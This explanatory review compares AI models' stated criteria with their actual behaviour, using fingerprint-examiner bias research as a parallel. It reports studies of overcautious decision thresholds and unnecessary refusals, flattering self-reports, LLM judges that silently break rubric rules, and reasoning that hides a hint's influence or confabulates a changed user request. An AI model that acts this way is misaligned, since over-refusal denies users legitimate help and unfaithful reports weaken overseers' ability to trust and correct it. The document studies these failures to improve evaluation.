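The judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, is one of the four models tested, although Mittal describes it as external to them. It also decided whether ambiguous responses were refusals. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with it on 43 of the 45 rule types for every model except o4-mini, including DeepSeek itself, so favouritism doesn't seem to be a problem there. For o4-mini, GPT-4o disagreed on 18 rules and classed 13 "absolute" rules as untestable. By GPT-4o's count, about half of o4-mini's categories had no testable rule.

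The predictions are a more serious problem. All the violations came from one set of harmful prompts, and for those prompts the program predicts a refusal whichever type of rule the model stated. The score is therefore close to a refusal rate, and a model gets no credit for describing its exceptions accurately. Some prompts also fit their category badly. For example, a request for help claiming part of a neighbour's yard counted as a request for burglary instructions.

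The models didn't all take the same test either. Each category had ten plain prompts and about 200 rewordings in dialect, in other languages or with misspellings. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the plain prompts but only 23% of the reworded ones. Mittal's violation counts imply that adaptive rules were tested only on the plain prompts, while other types were tested on the rewordings too. GPT-4.1 would then have mostly taken the easier test, since 32 of its 45 rules were adaptive. On absolute rules alone it scored 0.324, not far above DeepSeek's 0.264. Mittal also counted a refusal when Microsoft's content filter blocked a request before o4-mini could respond, so the filter may account for some of o4-mini's consistency.

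The ranking of the four models is therefore unreliable. But a simpler calculation, using only the plain prompts, still shows a gap between stated rules and behaviour. Llama's 36 absolute rules covered 360 of the 450 plain prompts, and it refused about 252 (56%) of the 450. Even if every refusal fell under an absolute rule, Llama failed to refuse at least about 108 requests that its rules required it to refuse. For DeepSeek, the minimum is about 43 of the 340 prompts covered by its absolute rules.

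A model's stated rule isn't always a better guide to what it should do than its actual decision. DeepSeek's stated rule was to refuse all religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. Most people would see nothing wrong with the post, so the mistake was in the stated rule. That mistake may partly reflect Mittal's instructions to give precise, testable criteria. Mittal acknowledges that this may push models towards more absolute rules than they would otherwise state.

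### Stated and actual thresholds

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to state as a number how they weigh a missed diagnosis against a false alarm. They then compared each answer with the weighting implied by the model's medical decisions. In separate prompts, each model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

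Leaving deferral aside, suppose a missed diagnosis costs M, a false alarm costs F, and the probability of illness is p. Diagnosing has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a model's stated view is that a missed diagnosis is four times as bad as a false alarm, it should diagnose whenever the probability is above 20%. If it diagnoses only above 50%, its decisions imply that the two mistakes are equally bad. Yamin and colleagues estimated which weighting of the two mistakes best fit each model's decisions, allowing for some randomness.

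Researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The models' decisions were fairly consistent with some weighting of the possible outcomes, but all the models struggled to report that weighting or to adopt a different one on request. Inferring the weighting from the decisions assumes that the probability a model reports is the one it uses in deciding. The results didn't change much when the researchers asked for that probability in several ways.

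For 44 open models, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured the threshold for acting separately from ability. They asked whether using a certain tool would be wise in a certain situation, and a fixed rule calculated how much the tool would help. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture to a room two steps too dry scores +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps from the same room scores −3. The right answer is yes whenever the score is above zero. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

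P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (score − t)))

The parameter a measures how sharply the model distinguishes helpful actions from harmful ones, and t is its threshold, the score at which the curve passes 50%. A positive t means the model is too cautious and answers yes too rarely. With reasoning off, Dong and colleagues could estimate thresholds well for 21 models, and 18 of those were too cautious. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10, so one was too cautious and the other too ready to act.

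Some of the models' apparent caution was only a preference for the word "no". When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, they found that 4 of 16 models had thresholds near zero and strongly tended to answer "no". A model's threshold on these questions was also almost unrelated to its threshold on three of four other tests of when to act.

Dong and colleagues found that the same model can be cautious on one task and hasty on another. They didn't ask the models to state their thresholds, but their results suggest that a general statement such as "I act only when action is clearly warranted" is unlikely to be accurate. A tester would have to compare the statement with a threshold measured on the specific task.

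### The reason for a single choice

A loan applicant or patient usually wants to know the reason for one decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high, and name the attribute that mattered most. Neither option was ever better on all four.

The researchers fitted a regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and used it to predict its choices on 100 others. The regression gives every attribute a weight and multiplies it by the difference between the two options, counting one step (from low to medium, for example) as 1. The weights in this example are invented:

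| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | +1 | 1.6 | +1.6 |
| Adherence | medium | high | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Safety | medium | high | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Durability | high | low | +2 | 0.5 | +1.0 |

The contributions add up to +1.2, so the predicted probability of choosing drug A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. The real regression also includes a constant to account for any tendency to choose whichever option comes first. Efficacy contributes most to the choice of drug A, so it is the inferred reason. If the model chooses drug A but names durability, the criterion with the widest visible gap, its stated reason counts as a mismatch.

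Across four model families, the regression predicted 80.4% of new choices. The attribute a model named matched the inferred one 61.0% of the time. At most three attributes can favour the chosen option, so even a model that named one of these at random would match fairly often.

But the 61% also understates the agreement, because the regression predicted the wrong option on 19.6% of choices. In those cases, its inferred reason favours the option that the model rejected, so the model's stated reason will almost certainly differ. If it differed in all of them, the stated reason matched the inferred one on 61.0 ÷ 80.4, or about 76%, of the choices that the regression predicted correctly.

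Many of the remaining mismatches were close calls. In another analysis, Freedman and Toni inferred the reason from the option the model had chosen. Stated and inferred reasons differed in 42% of cases when the top two attributes contributed almost equally, and in 11% when one stood out most clearly. It would be harsh to call a model's account wrong because it named the second of two nearly equal reasons, but this doesn't explain the mismatches where one attribute clearly stood out.

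The researchers also tested which attribute mattered more. In 314 cases where the attribute the system named differed from the one inferred by regression, they removed one of the two from the description and asked again. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36%. The regression was therefore usually the better guide to what influenced the choice, although the named attribute often had some influence.

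When the models instead scored the importance of every attribute in a fresh session, their answers were more repeatable but matched the inferred reason no more often (61.3%). Still, the models weren't naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

### Explanations that help predict the next decision

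The best evidence in favour of AI explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that an explanation that reveals a model's criteria should help a reader predict what the model will do next. This is a harder test than the white-box study's, which used an examiner's markings to predict her conclusion about the same prints.

A model first judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer on a similar case that differed in one or two features. They did this once knowing only the first answer, and once with the explanation as well. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

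gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 75% to 82.5%, they add 7.5 of a possible 25 percentage points, a gain of 30%. In tests on 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

An explanation could help predict a model's behaviour just by giving a sensible rationale that would apply to any model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues had other models explain the same answers. Those explanations were less useful for predicting the first model's behaviour, even when a stronger model wrote them. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its criteria that an outsider can't work out from the answer.

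Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

That example suggests a hidden preference about gender, but across predictions of people's income, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, and not when they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers think the models mostly had trouble expressing how they used complicated information, and weren't generally hiding a social bias.

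### Descriptions of general tendencies

Models do worse when they describe how they behave across many situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, then measured how often the models did. Within each of nine sets of tests, they calculated the correlation between a model's predicted and actual rates, for example across academic subjects. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 means no relationship.

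| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general, shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself, shown the same questions | 0.35 |
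| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance, but if models had special knowledge of themselves, asking about "you" should have worked clearly better than asking about AI in general. Models weren't much better at using their own records. When given a list of a model's past results, a separate model predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19).

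Most of the 0.24 apparently comes from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Without the comparison with other models, researchers might have taken the whole figure as evidence of self-knowledge. A little may be specific to the model, because a model's prediction about itself still added some information, with a correlation of 0.12, after Blandfort and Pawar accounted for how other models behaved.

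The self-descriptions were also flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3's prediction was that it would never give in to pushback, whatever the subject. (The researchers added the comparison with AI in general after seeing the results, so it's less firm than their main findings.)

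These findings seem to conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues, whose models did reveal something about themselves. The results may differ because Mayne's models explained a single answer in the same response. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that whatever determines one answer is present in the model's calculations while it produces that answer, whereas nothing in the model records how often it behaves a certain way across situations. If this plausible guess is right, a triage model's reason for sending one patient to the emergency room deserves more trust than its general account of how it treats patients.

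Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used a questionnaire instead. Earlier researchers had given models human personality tests, whose questions may be wrong for a machine. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviors that vary between AI models, such as unnecessary refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and had 25 models answer each one 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, and each model's scores barely changed from run to run.

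However, the scores barely predicted behaviour. When 151 people rated samples of the models' writing for the same traits, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.09 with the models' own answers. For caution, which the human raters judged most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but with only 25 models this could be chance, and the models' self-ratings for verbosity didn't predict how many words they wrote.

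Contreras also had AI judges rate the writing. For responsiveness, which covers how much a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for testing several traits. Even so, a developer who used only AI judges to check a model's self-description might reach too favourable a conclusion.

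### Rubrics that don't settle the verdict

A person can give the model a written rubric instead of asking it to state its own criteria, but the rubric may not determine the answer. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone who asks how to get to campus. One reply lists two ways to travel and their cost, and the other recommends one way in a few words. If the rubric rewards options, cost information, a clear recommendation and brevity, each reply meets two of the four criteria. The winner then depends on weights that the rubric doesn't give, so an AI judge that picks one has added a criterion of its own.

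To find out how often this happens, the researchers gave six open models lists showing which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. A response could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The researchers told the models to mark any other unequal pair as undetermined, and not to weight the criteria or decide by majority. The models made no mistakes on pairs with a clear winner or a tie. But on 1,345 pairs where each response was better on at least one criterion, they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

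Some of those choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. In the 577 cases where the model chose the same response both times, it always chose the one that was better on more criteria. The models' decisions therefore followed majority voting, which their instructions had explicitly banned.

Reasoning almost eliminated this error. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the explicit rule twice in 9,720 judgments. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which had to read and score the responses itself, never picked a winner in 400 judgments of conflicting pairs when it had the explicit rule. When the instructions left the trade-offs open, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it didn't state what it had assumed about the weights.

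Picking a winner can be acceptable when nobody has forbidden it, and many users would want one. But someone who reads the rubric and the verdict together will think the rubric produced the verdict. Pan and colleagues recommend that the evaluator declare any extra assumption used to reach a verdict.

A judge can also follow the rule and still disagree with people about the scores. The test used 23 pairs of responses in which four human raters agreed that each response was better on at least one criterion. GPT-6.1-sol, given the explicit rule, still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. In all 16, it scored one response ahead or level on every criterion, so its verdict was consistent with the rule. As with the examiners' 12-point records, a reviewer can't tell from this whether the scores led to the verdict.

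The numbers on a rubric's scale can affect the verdict. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed rating scales without changing the descriptions, so that, for example, 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then subtracted each reversed score from 6 to convert it back to the original scale. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same verdict either way.

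Judges' scores can vary even when the test stays the same, so the researchers repeated the original test and measured how much more the scores changed when the scale was reversed. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 gave the same score 98% of the time with the original scale and 81% with the reversed one, a gap of 17 percentage points. For gpt-5.4 the figures were 86% and 82%. The two judges look about equally robust if a tester checks only the reversed scale, but Gemma is much more sensitive to the numbering.

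Across seven judges and five sets of test items, the gap was more than 2 points in 30 of 35 combinations. For gpt-5.4, it was about 4 points or less on four sets and 16 points on the set with a ten-point scale. A reversed scale is unusual, so some judges may have made mistakes using it. But whether mistakes or habit caused the gap, the rubric's descriptions don't fully explain the scores.

Most judges were least affected when they checked whether a summary agreed with its source, and most affected when they rated its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge is more consistent when it can compare the response with something concrete. As a partial remedy, they averaged the scores from both versions of the scale, which improved agreement with human raters in 13 of 14 comparisons but required running every judgment twice.

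### How much survives the objections

Some of these studies infer the true criterion from a fitted model, which may be wrong. Freedman and Toni's regression assumes that attributes have fixed weights that simply add up. Suppose a model rejects any drug with low safety and otherwise chooses the more effective one. It could accurately name safety as its reason while the regression identified efficacy as the main factor. Freedman and Toni got similar results with two other kinds of fitted model, and removing the inferred attribute changed more choices. That supports their general finding that stated reasons are only partly accurate, but the 61% shouldn't be read as the share of explanations that are true. Yamin and colleagues' estimated costs depend on similar assumptions.

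The objection doesn't apply to Mayne and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar, or Contreras, who compared models' statements with their behaviour directly, so their results don't depend on the regressions being right.

Another objection is that the tasks are artificial. Few people choose a drug from four words in a table, and a forced choice can create a preference where none exists. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) shows that the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on how researchers ask. In its version of a set of moral dilemmas, a model could answer that the two actions were equal or that it depended. The researchers left those answers out when they ranked the model's preferences, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a preference in those cases.

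This weakens the studies that rely on forced choices between invented options. It matters less for Contreras, whose prompts resembled ordinary requests, and for Mayne and colleagues, who took most of their cases from real medical, business and census records. But those records come from popular public datasets that the models may have seen in training. Also, none of these studies followed an AI system through its everyday work.

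Many of the models are also out of date. Mittal tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and Freedman and Toni tested small models such as GPT-5-mini. Since a new version can reverse most of its predecessor's decisions, these studies' figures for particular models are of little use in choosing a system now. Failures to follow an explicit rule are the most likely to disappear, because reasoning already removed nearly all of them in Pan and colleagues' simplest test.

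Two of the findings hold for more recent models. GPT-6.1-sol still added unstated assumptions when the rubric left the trade-offs unspecified. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour. The estimated improvement in correlation was 0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

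## Experiments that change the evidence or train in a known criterion

A stated criterion can predict decisions without causing any of them, as the records of examiners with a 12-point rule suggest. A regression on an AI system's choices has a similar weakness, because it identifies features that correlate with the choices whether or not the system used them.

A tester can learn more about what caused a decision by changing one thing and holding everything else fixed. To check the lending model's stated 40% debt rule, for example, the tester could submit one application at 39% and an otherwise identical one at 41%. If the decision stays the same, the rule didn't determine it in that case.

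Examiners and AI systems also change some decisions when nothing in the evidence has changed, so the tester needs a baseline:

effect = share of decisions that change with altered evidence − share that change on a plain repeat

Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) similarly distinguish unreliable examiners, who give different answers to the same prints, from "biasable" examiners, whose judgments are influenced by psychological factors such as pressure from detectives. A retest measures only unreliability, so to measure bias, researchers have to supply misleading information themselves.

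### Old cases with a new story

Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, suspected that what fingerprint examiners know about a case affects their conclusions. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Dave Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain that it didn't and urged Dror not to waste his time, but they ran the experiment together.

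Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the next 12 months. For each examiner, the researchers found a pair of fingerprints that the examiner had judged to match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

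A colleague then gave each examiner the old pair of prints during normal work and described it as the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched to Brandon Mayfield. Each examiner was told to ignore this background and judge only the prints. One examiner again judged the prints a match, three now judged that they came from different fingers, and one found too little information to decide.

The experiment had no comparison group that re-examined old pairs without the story. The 2012 retest by Ulery and colleagues can partly fill the gap, since it tried to keep biasing information out. Its examiners changed about 11% of their identifications after seven months. At that rate, at least four of five examiners would change their decisions in about one in 1,500 such experiments. If the pairs were difficult ones, on which examiners changed 31% of identifications, this would happen in about one in 29.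 The story therefore very probably had an effect, but five examiners are too few to show how large it was. The 95% range for the share who would change runs from about 28% to over 99%.

Dror and colleagues defended the sample size by arguing that if they had tested ten times as many examiners and none of the additional ones had changed their decisions, roughly 10% would still have been susceptible. But examiners change identifications about that often without any misleading story, so the defence doesn't work without a control group.

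The Mayfield story was also unusually strong because it nearly gave the examiner an answer. It pushed the examiner towards exclusion, whereas the greater worry in court is a false identification.

Dror and Charlton followed up with six examiners and more ordinary information. Each examiner received eight prints from their own past cases, some with a remark such as that the suspect had confessed or was in custody. Four of the six changed at least one conclusion, and one changed three. Slides on the US National Academies website present this experiment as an answer to objections that the first sample was too small or the story too strange.

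The share of judgments that changed is a better measure than the share of examiners, which makes the result look nearly as bad as that of the Mayfield experiment. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that 17% of judgments changed when examiners believed that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The retest baseline is about 10%, and with at most 48 judgments, the difference could easily be due to chance.

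### Examiners' replies and larger tests

Many examiners took the experiments as an insult. In a 2007 letter quoted in Pacific Standard, Martin Leadbetter, then chairman of the Fingerprint Society, wrote that an examiner swayed by stories and gory images was either incapable of the job or "so immature that he/she should seek employment at Disneyland". His claim is hard to test, because it counts anyone who changes a conclusion as incapable or immature. It also doesn't fit the five experienced examiners in the Mayfield experiment very well. Charlton, by contrast, said he felt he had shot his profession in the foot.

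Lisa Hall and Emma Player, researchers in British law enforcement, gave a better reply by testing 70 examiners from London's Metropolitan Police. The examiners all compared the same partial print on a £50 note with the same set of exemplars. Half read that the case was a forgery, and the other half read that it was a murder. Half of the murder group felt emotionally affected, compared with 6% of the forgery group, but the two groups reached very similar conclusions.

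Dror objected that participants must believe the story for it to influence them fully, and criticised in-house research that sets out to defend current practice. Hall and Player answered that their participants hadn't known the aim of the study, and that the final decision was what mattered.

Their result is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't contradict Dror's. Learning of a confession or an FBI error gives an examiner a reason to expect that the prints do or don't match. Learning that the crime was a murder rather than a forgery is more upsetting, but it gives no such reason. With one print and about 35 examiners in each group, the test could also have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

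A colleague's opinion can also point an examiner to an answer. In the Mayfield case, the FBI examiner John Massey knew before he looked at the prints that another examiner had declared a match, though he denied feeling pressure to agree. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, tested whether context influences people checking someone else's work. Context influenced both laypeople and fingerprint specialists, but it influenced laypeople more. Specialists tended to become more reluctant to reach a conclusion, which is much less dangerous than agreeing with a colleague's mistake.

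The exemplar can influence an examiner too. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether latents were good enough to compare. Examiners were more inclined to accept a latent when they saw it next to a non-matching exemplar than when they saw it alone. The quality of the latent hadn't changed, so the exemplar must have affected how they saw the latent or how much they required of it.

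Researchers have found similar effects in many other fields. DNA analysts interpreted the same mixed sample differently if they knew that a suspect had accepted a plea bargain. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that counted 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines. That is good evidence that the bias exists, but a count of positive studies doesn't measure how often it changes a conclusion in casework. Dror and colleagues noted that in their earlier work with students, emotional stories had little effect on clear pairs of prints, so ordinary cases with good prints may be fairly safe.

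### What to hide from an examiner

Laboratories can reduce the problem by hiding information that examiners don't need, and some now do. But they have to decide what counts as unnecessary. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* sets out a definition that builds on the two probabilities an examiner is supposed to weigh. A piece of information is irrelevant to the task if it changes neither of them:

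P(marks, if same source) = P(marks, if same source, given the information)

P(marks, if different sources) = P(marks, if different sources, given the information)

An examiner should know if a latent print came from a curved surface, because the surface may have distorted it. A confession makes the suspect more likely to be guilty, which is for the jury to weigh, but it doesn't change the print the suspect's finger would leave on a glass.

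Some examiners reply that context makes their decisions more accurate, and they may be right. In the first section's invented table of 100 mated and 100 nonmated pairs, an examiner who required very strong agreement made 50 correct identifications and 1 false one. If a confession leads her to accept strong agreement as well, she makes 85 correct and 10 false. If every pair she doesn't identify counts as a verdict of "different sources", she is now right on 175 of the 200 pairs instead of 149.

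But each identification is now much weaker evidence. An identification was 50 times as likely for a mated pair as for a nonmated one under the strict policy, but only 8.5 times as likely under the looser one. The jury then hears about the confession separately and counts it twice. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a statistical model of this process, in which irrelevant information lowers examiners' thresholds and markedly raises the risk of convicting an innocent person.

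The examiner has to see the exemplar to compare it with the latent, so Dror's remedy is to control when she sees it. She first records what she sees in the latent alone, and only then receives the exemplar and any relevant background. Pacific Standard describes a British murder case in which a police expert first wrote down which characters a blurred number plate could and couldn't contain. He later viewed the image beside the suspect's plate and reached conclusions that conflicted with his notes. The notes didn't prevent the change, but they allowed the defence to find it.

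### Adding a hint to a question

AI researchers run a similar experiment on reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers add a hint to a question and, if it changes the answer, check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 2023. They gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right one was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position on new questions, and that their explanations never mentioned the reordering. When that option was wrong, the models still produced detailed arguments for it.

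Unlike those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 were trained to reason at length. Anthropic tested both in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), using six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer and an answer hidden in a file's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

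The result depends on how researchers choose the cases to count. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful procedure:

- Ask a question without a hint, and keep it only if the model answers correctly.
- Ask again with a hint that suggests a particular wrong answer.
- Keep the cases in which the model switches to that wrong answer.
- Have another model judge whether the working acknowledges the hint's influence.

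The score is the share of switched answers whose working acknowledges the hint. If 600 questions pass the first step, 200 answers switch, and 50 of those acknowledge the hint in their working, the score is 25%. Because the questions are open-ended, an answer that changed at random would usually change to something other than the suggested wrong answer. This avoids much of the baseline problem in the Mayfield experiment.

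A model's working can actively mislead as well as omit a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a trigonometry problem to which researchers added the hint that the answer was 4. The model's working contained an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. Measurements of its internal activity indicated that the model had started from 4 and worked backwards to find a value that would produce it. British examiners under the old 16-point rule described doing something similar, first becoming convinced and then teasing out the points.

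### Hints in emails and files

Most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message. An AI agent that handles someone's correspondence may instead find it in an email or a set of notes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues compared these routes in 15 models with publicly available weights in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026). Each of the 5,000 prompts had a cue to the user's preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. It appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output.

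They also required the working to contain a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just a mention of it. Suppose 50 of 100 answers follow the preference, and the working records that decision in 20 of those 50. The disclosure rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, and 30 of all 100 answers follow the preference with no record of a decision to do so.

All 15 models disclosed less often when the cue came through a tool than when the same text came in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also disclosed less often when they had to infer the preference. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and user-message cues by at most 7 points. Asking them to name their sources narrowed the gap in seven models, but in some cases only because they disclosed cues in the user's message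 less often.

The exact rates are less certain than these patterns. A second AI judge gave higher disclosure rates for every model. Answers could also match the cue by coincidence. Each preference had two sides, and the researchers cued both equally often, so a model that ignored the cues and always took its favourite side would match the cue about half the time. Across the four conditions, answers matched the cue 43% to 58% of the time.

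Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting a case only if the model had taken no firm position without the cue. But some of the matches are probably still coincidences, and in those cases there was no influence to disclose in the working. If cues from tools influence answers less, coincidence could also explain part of the gap between the two routes. *CRoS* avoids this problem by counting only switches from a right answer to one particular wrong answer, but its method works only for questions with right answers.

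### Changing the model's internal activity

Researchers can also keep the question the same and alter the model's calculations. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a small reasoning model for a haiku about a quark, added the concept "antibiotic" to its internal activity, and warned it about the true topic. The model's working included a claim that the user had corrected the request to antibiotics, which the user had never mentioned. The model then wrote a haiku about antibiotics.

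In other runs, the model's reasoning presented the injected topic as the user's original request and the true topic as the correction. Whichever explanation the model gave, its haiku was about the injected topic. The researchers know these explanations are false because they injected the topic themselves.

No experiment on examiners can do this. Dror could change what an examiner was told about a case, but he couldn't tell whether this information changed what she saw in the print or only how much agreement between prints she required. He also had to find a different pair of prints for each examiner, from a case about five years old, whereas a tester can rerun a model with and without the hint.

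Still, a hint experiment tests only whether a model mentions a cause without being asked. A model that leaves a hint out of its working might still report the hint's influence accurately when asked. To test that, researchers need a criterion that they know in advance and can ask about directly.

### Planting the criterion

Researchers have to infer a human examiner's real criterion from her decisions, but they can train an AI system to use a criterion they chose. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

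They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The character prefers the option with the higher score:

score = sum of (weight × value of the attribute, on a common scale)

For instance, suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of +100 and floor space a weight of −60, and ignores everything else. A bright, large condo with values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for floor space scores 90 − 48 = 42. A dimmer, smaller one with values of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 60 − 6 = 54, so Macbeth chooses the smaller one. Most people would guess that he prefers more floor space. The weights had to be random so that a model couldn't report them correctly just by using common sense.

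The training data consisted of 50 choices for each character and never contained the weights. After training, the researchers had each model make new choices and used a regression to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate sessions, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model couldn't see its own choices when it answered, so it couldn't work out the weights from them.

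| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights inferred from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Inferred weights and the original, untrained model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Inferred weights and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice at accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models had learned the preferences well and could partly report them. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so anyone who relied on a single reported weight would often be badly wrong. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into the models. For GPT-4o, the correlation for those preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

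This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a regression on untrained preferences, because the researchers chose the true weights and knew that they combined by addition. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights. The comparison is loose, since those people were reporting their own preferences rather than ones an experimenter had installed.

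Plunkett and colleagues also identified a gap in their evidence. Training on choices may have given the models two separate habits, choosing small condos and stating a preference for them. The statement would then be accurate, but it wouldn't come from whatever makes the choices.

### Faithful reports and grounded reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tried to close that gap by testing whether reports are grounded as well as faithful. A report is faithful but not grounded if one habit produces the choices and a separate habit produces the statements.

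They planted the same kind of random preferences in Qwen3-32B, an open model. They trained only an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, and never trained it on reports. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the preference weights the model reported and those inferred from its choices.

| Training steps | Planted weights and choices | Choices and reports (faithfulness) |
|---|---|---|
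| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well before it could describe how it chose. Between the two points, its decisions improved modestly while its reports went from nearly useless to fairly good. A tester who looked only at the decisions would have had no reason to expect the change in the reports. Smaller models also learned to choose well but never learned to report accurately. For two of them, reports were negatively correlated with choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

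Atkinson and colleagues then examined where the two versions stored their preferences. The model processes text through 64 layers in sequence. Removing the adapter from successive layers showed that the later version's preferences were stored about five or six layers earlier than the other version's. The researchers suspect that the parts of the model that produce descriptions can use information only if it is available early enough. In a 14-billion-parameter model that normally couldn't report its preferences, training only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate, which supports that explanation.

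Their test of grounding asks whether the same components matter for choosing and for reporting. The researchers trained small new adapters in pairs, one on top of the early version and one on top of the later version, with each pair learning the same new character. They gradually turned each new adapter up from zero and estimated how much each of its components contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once for choices and once for reports, which gave two long lists of numbers, and compared the lists:

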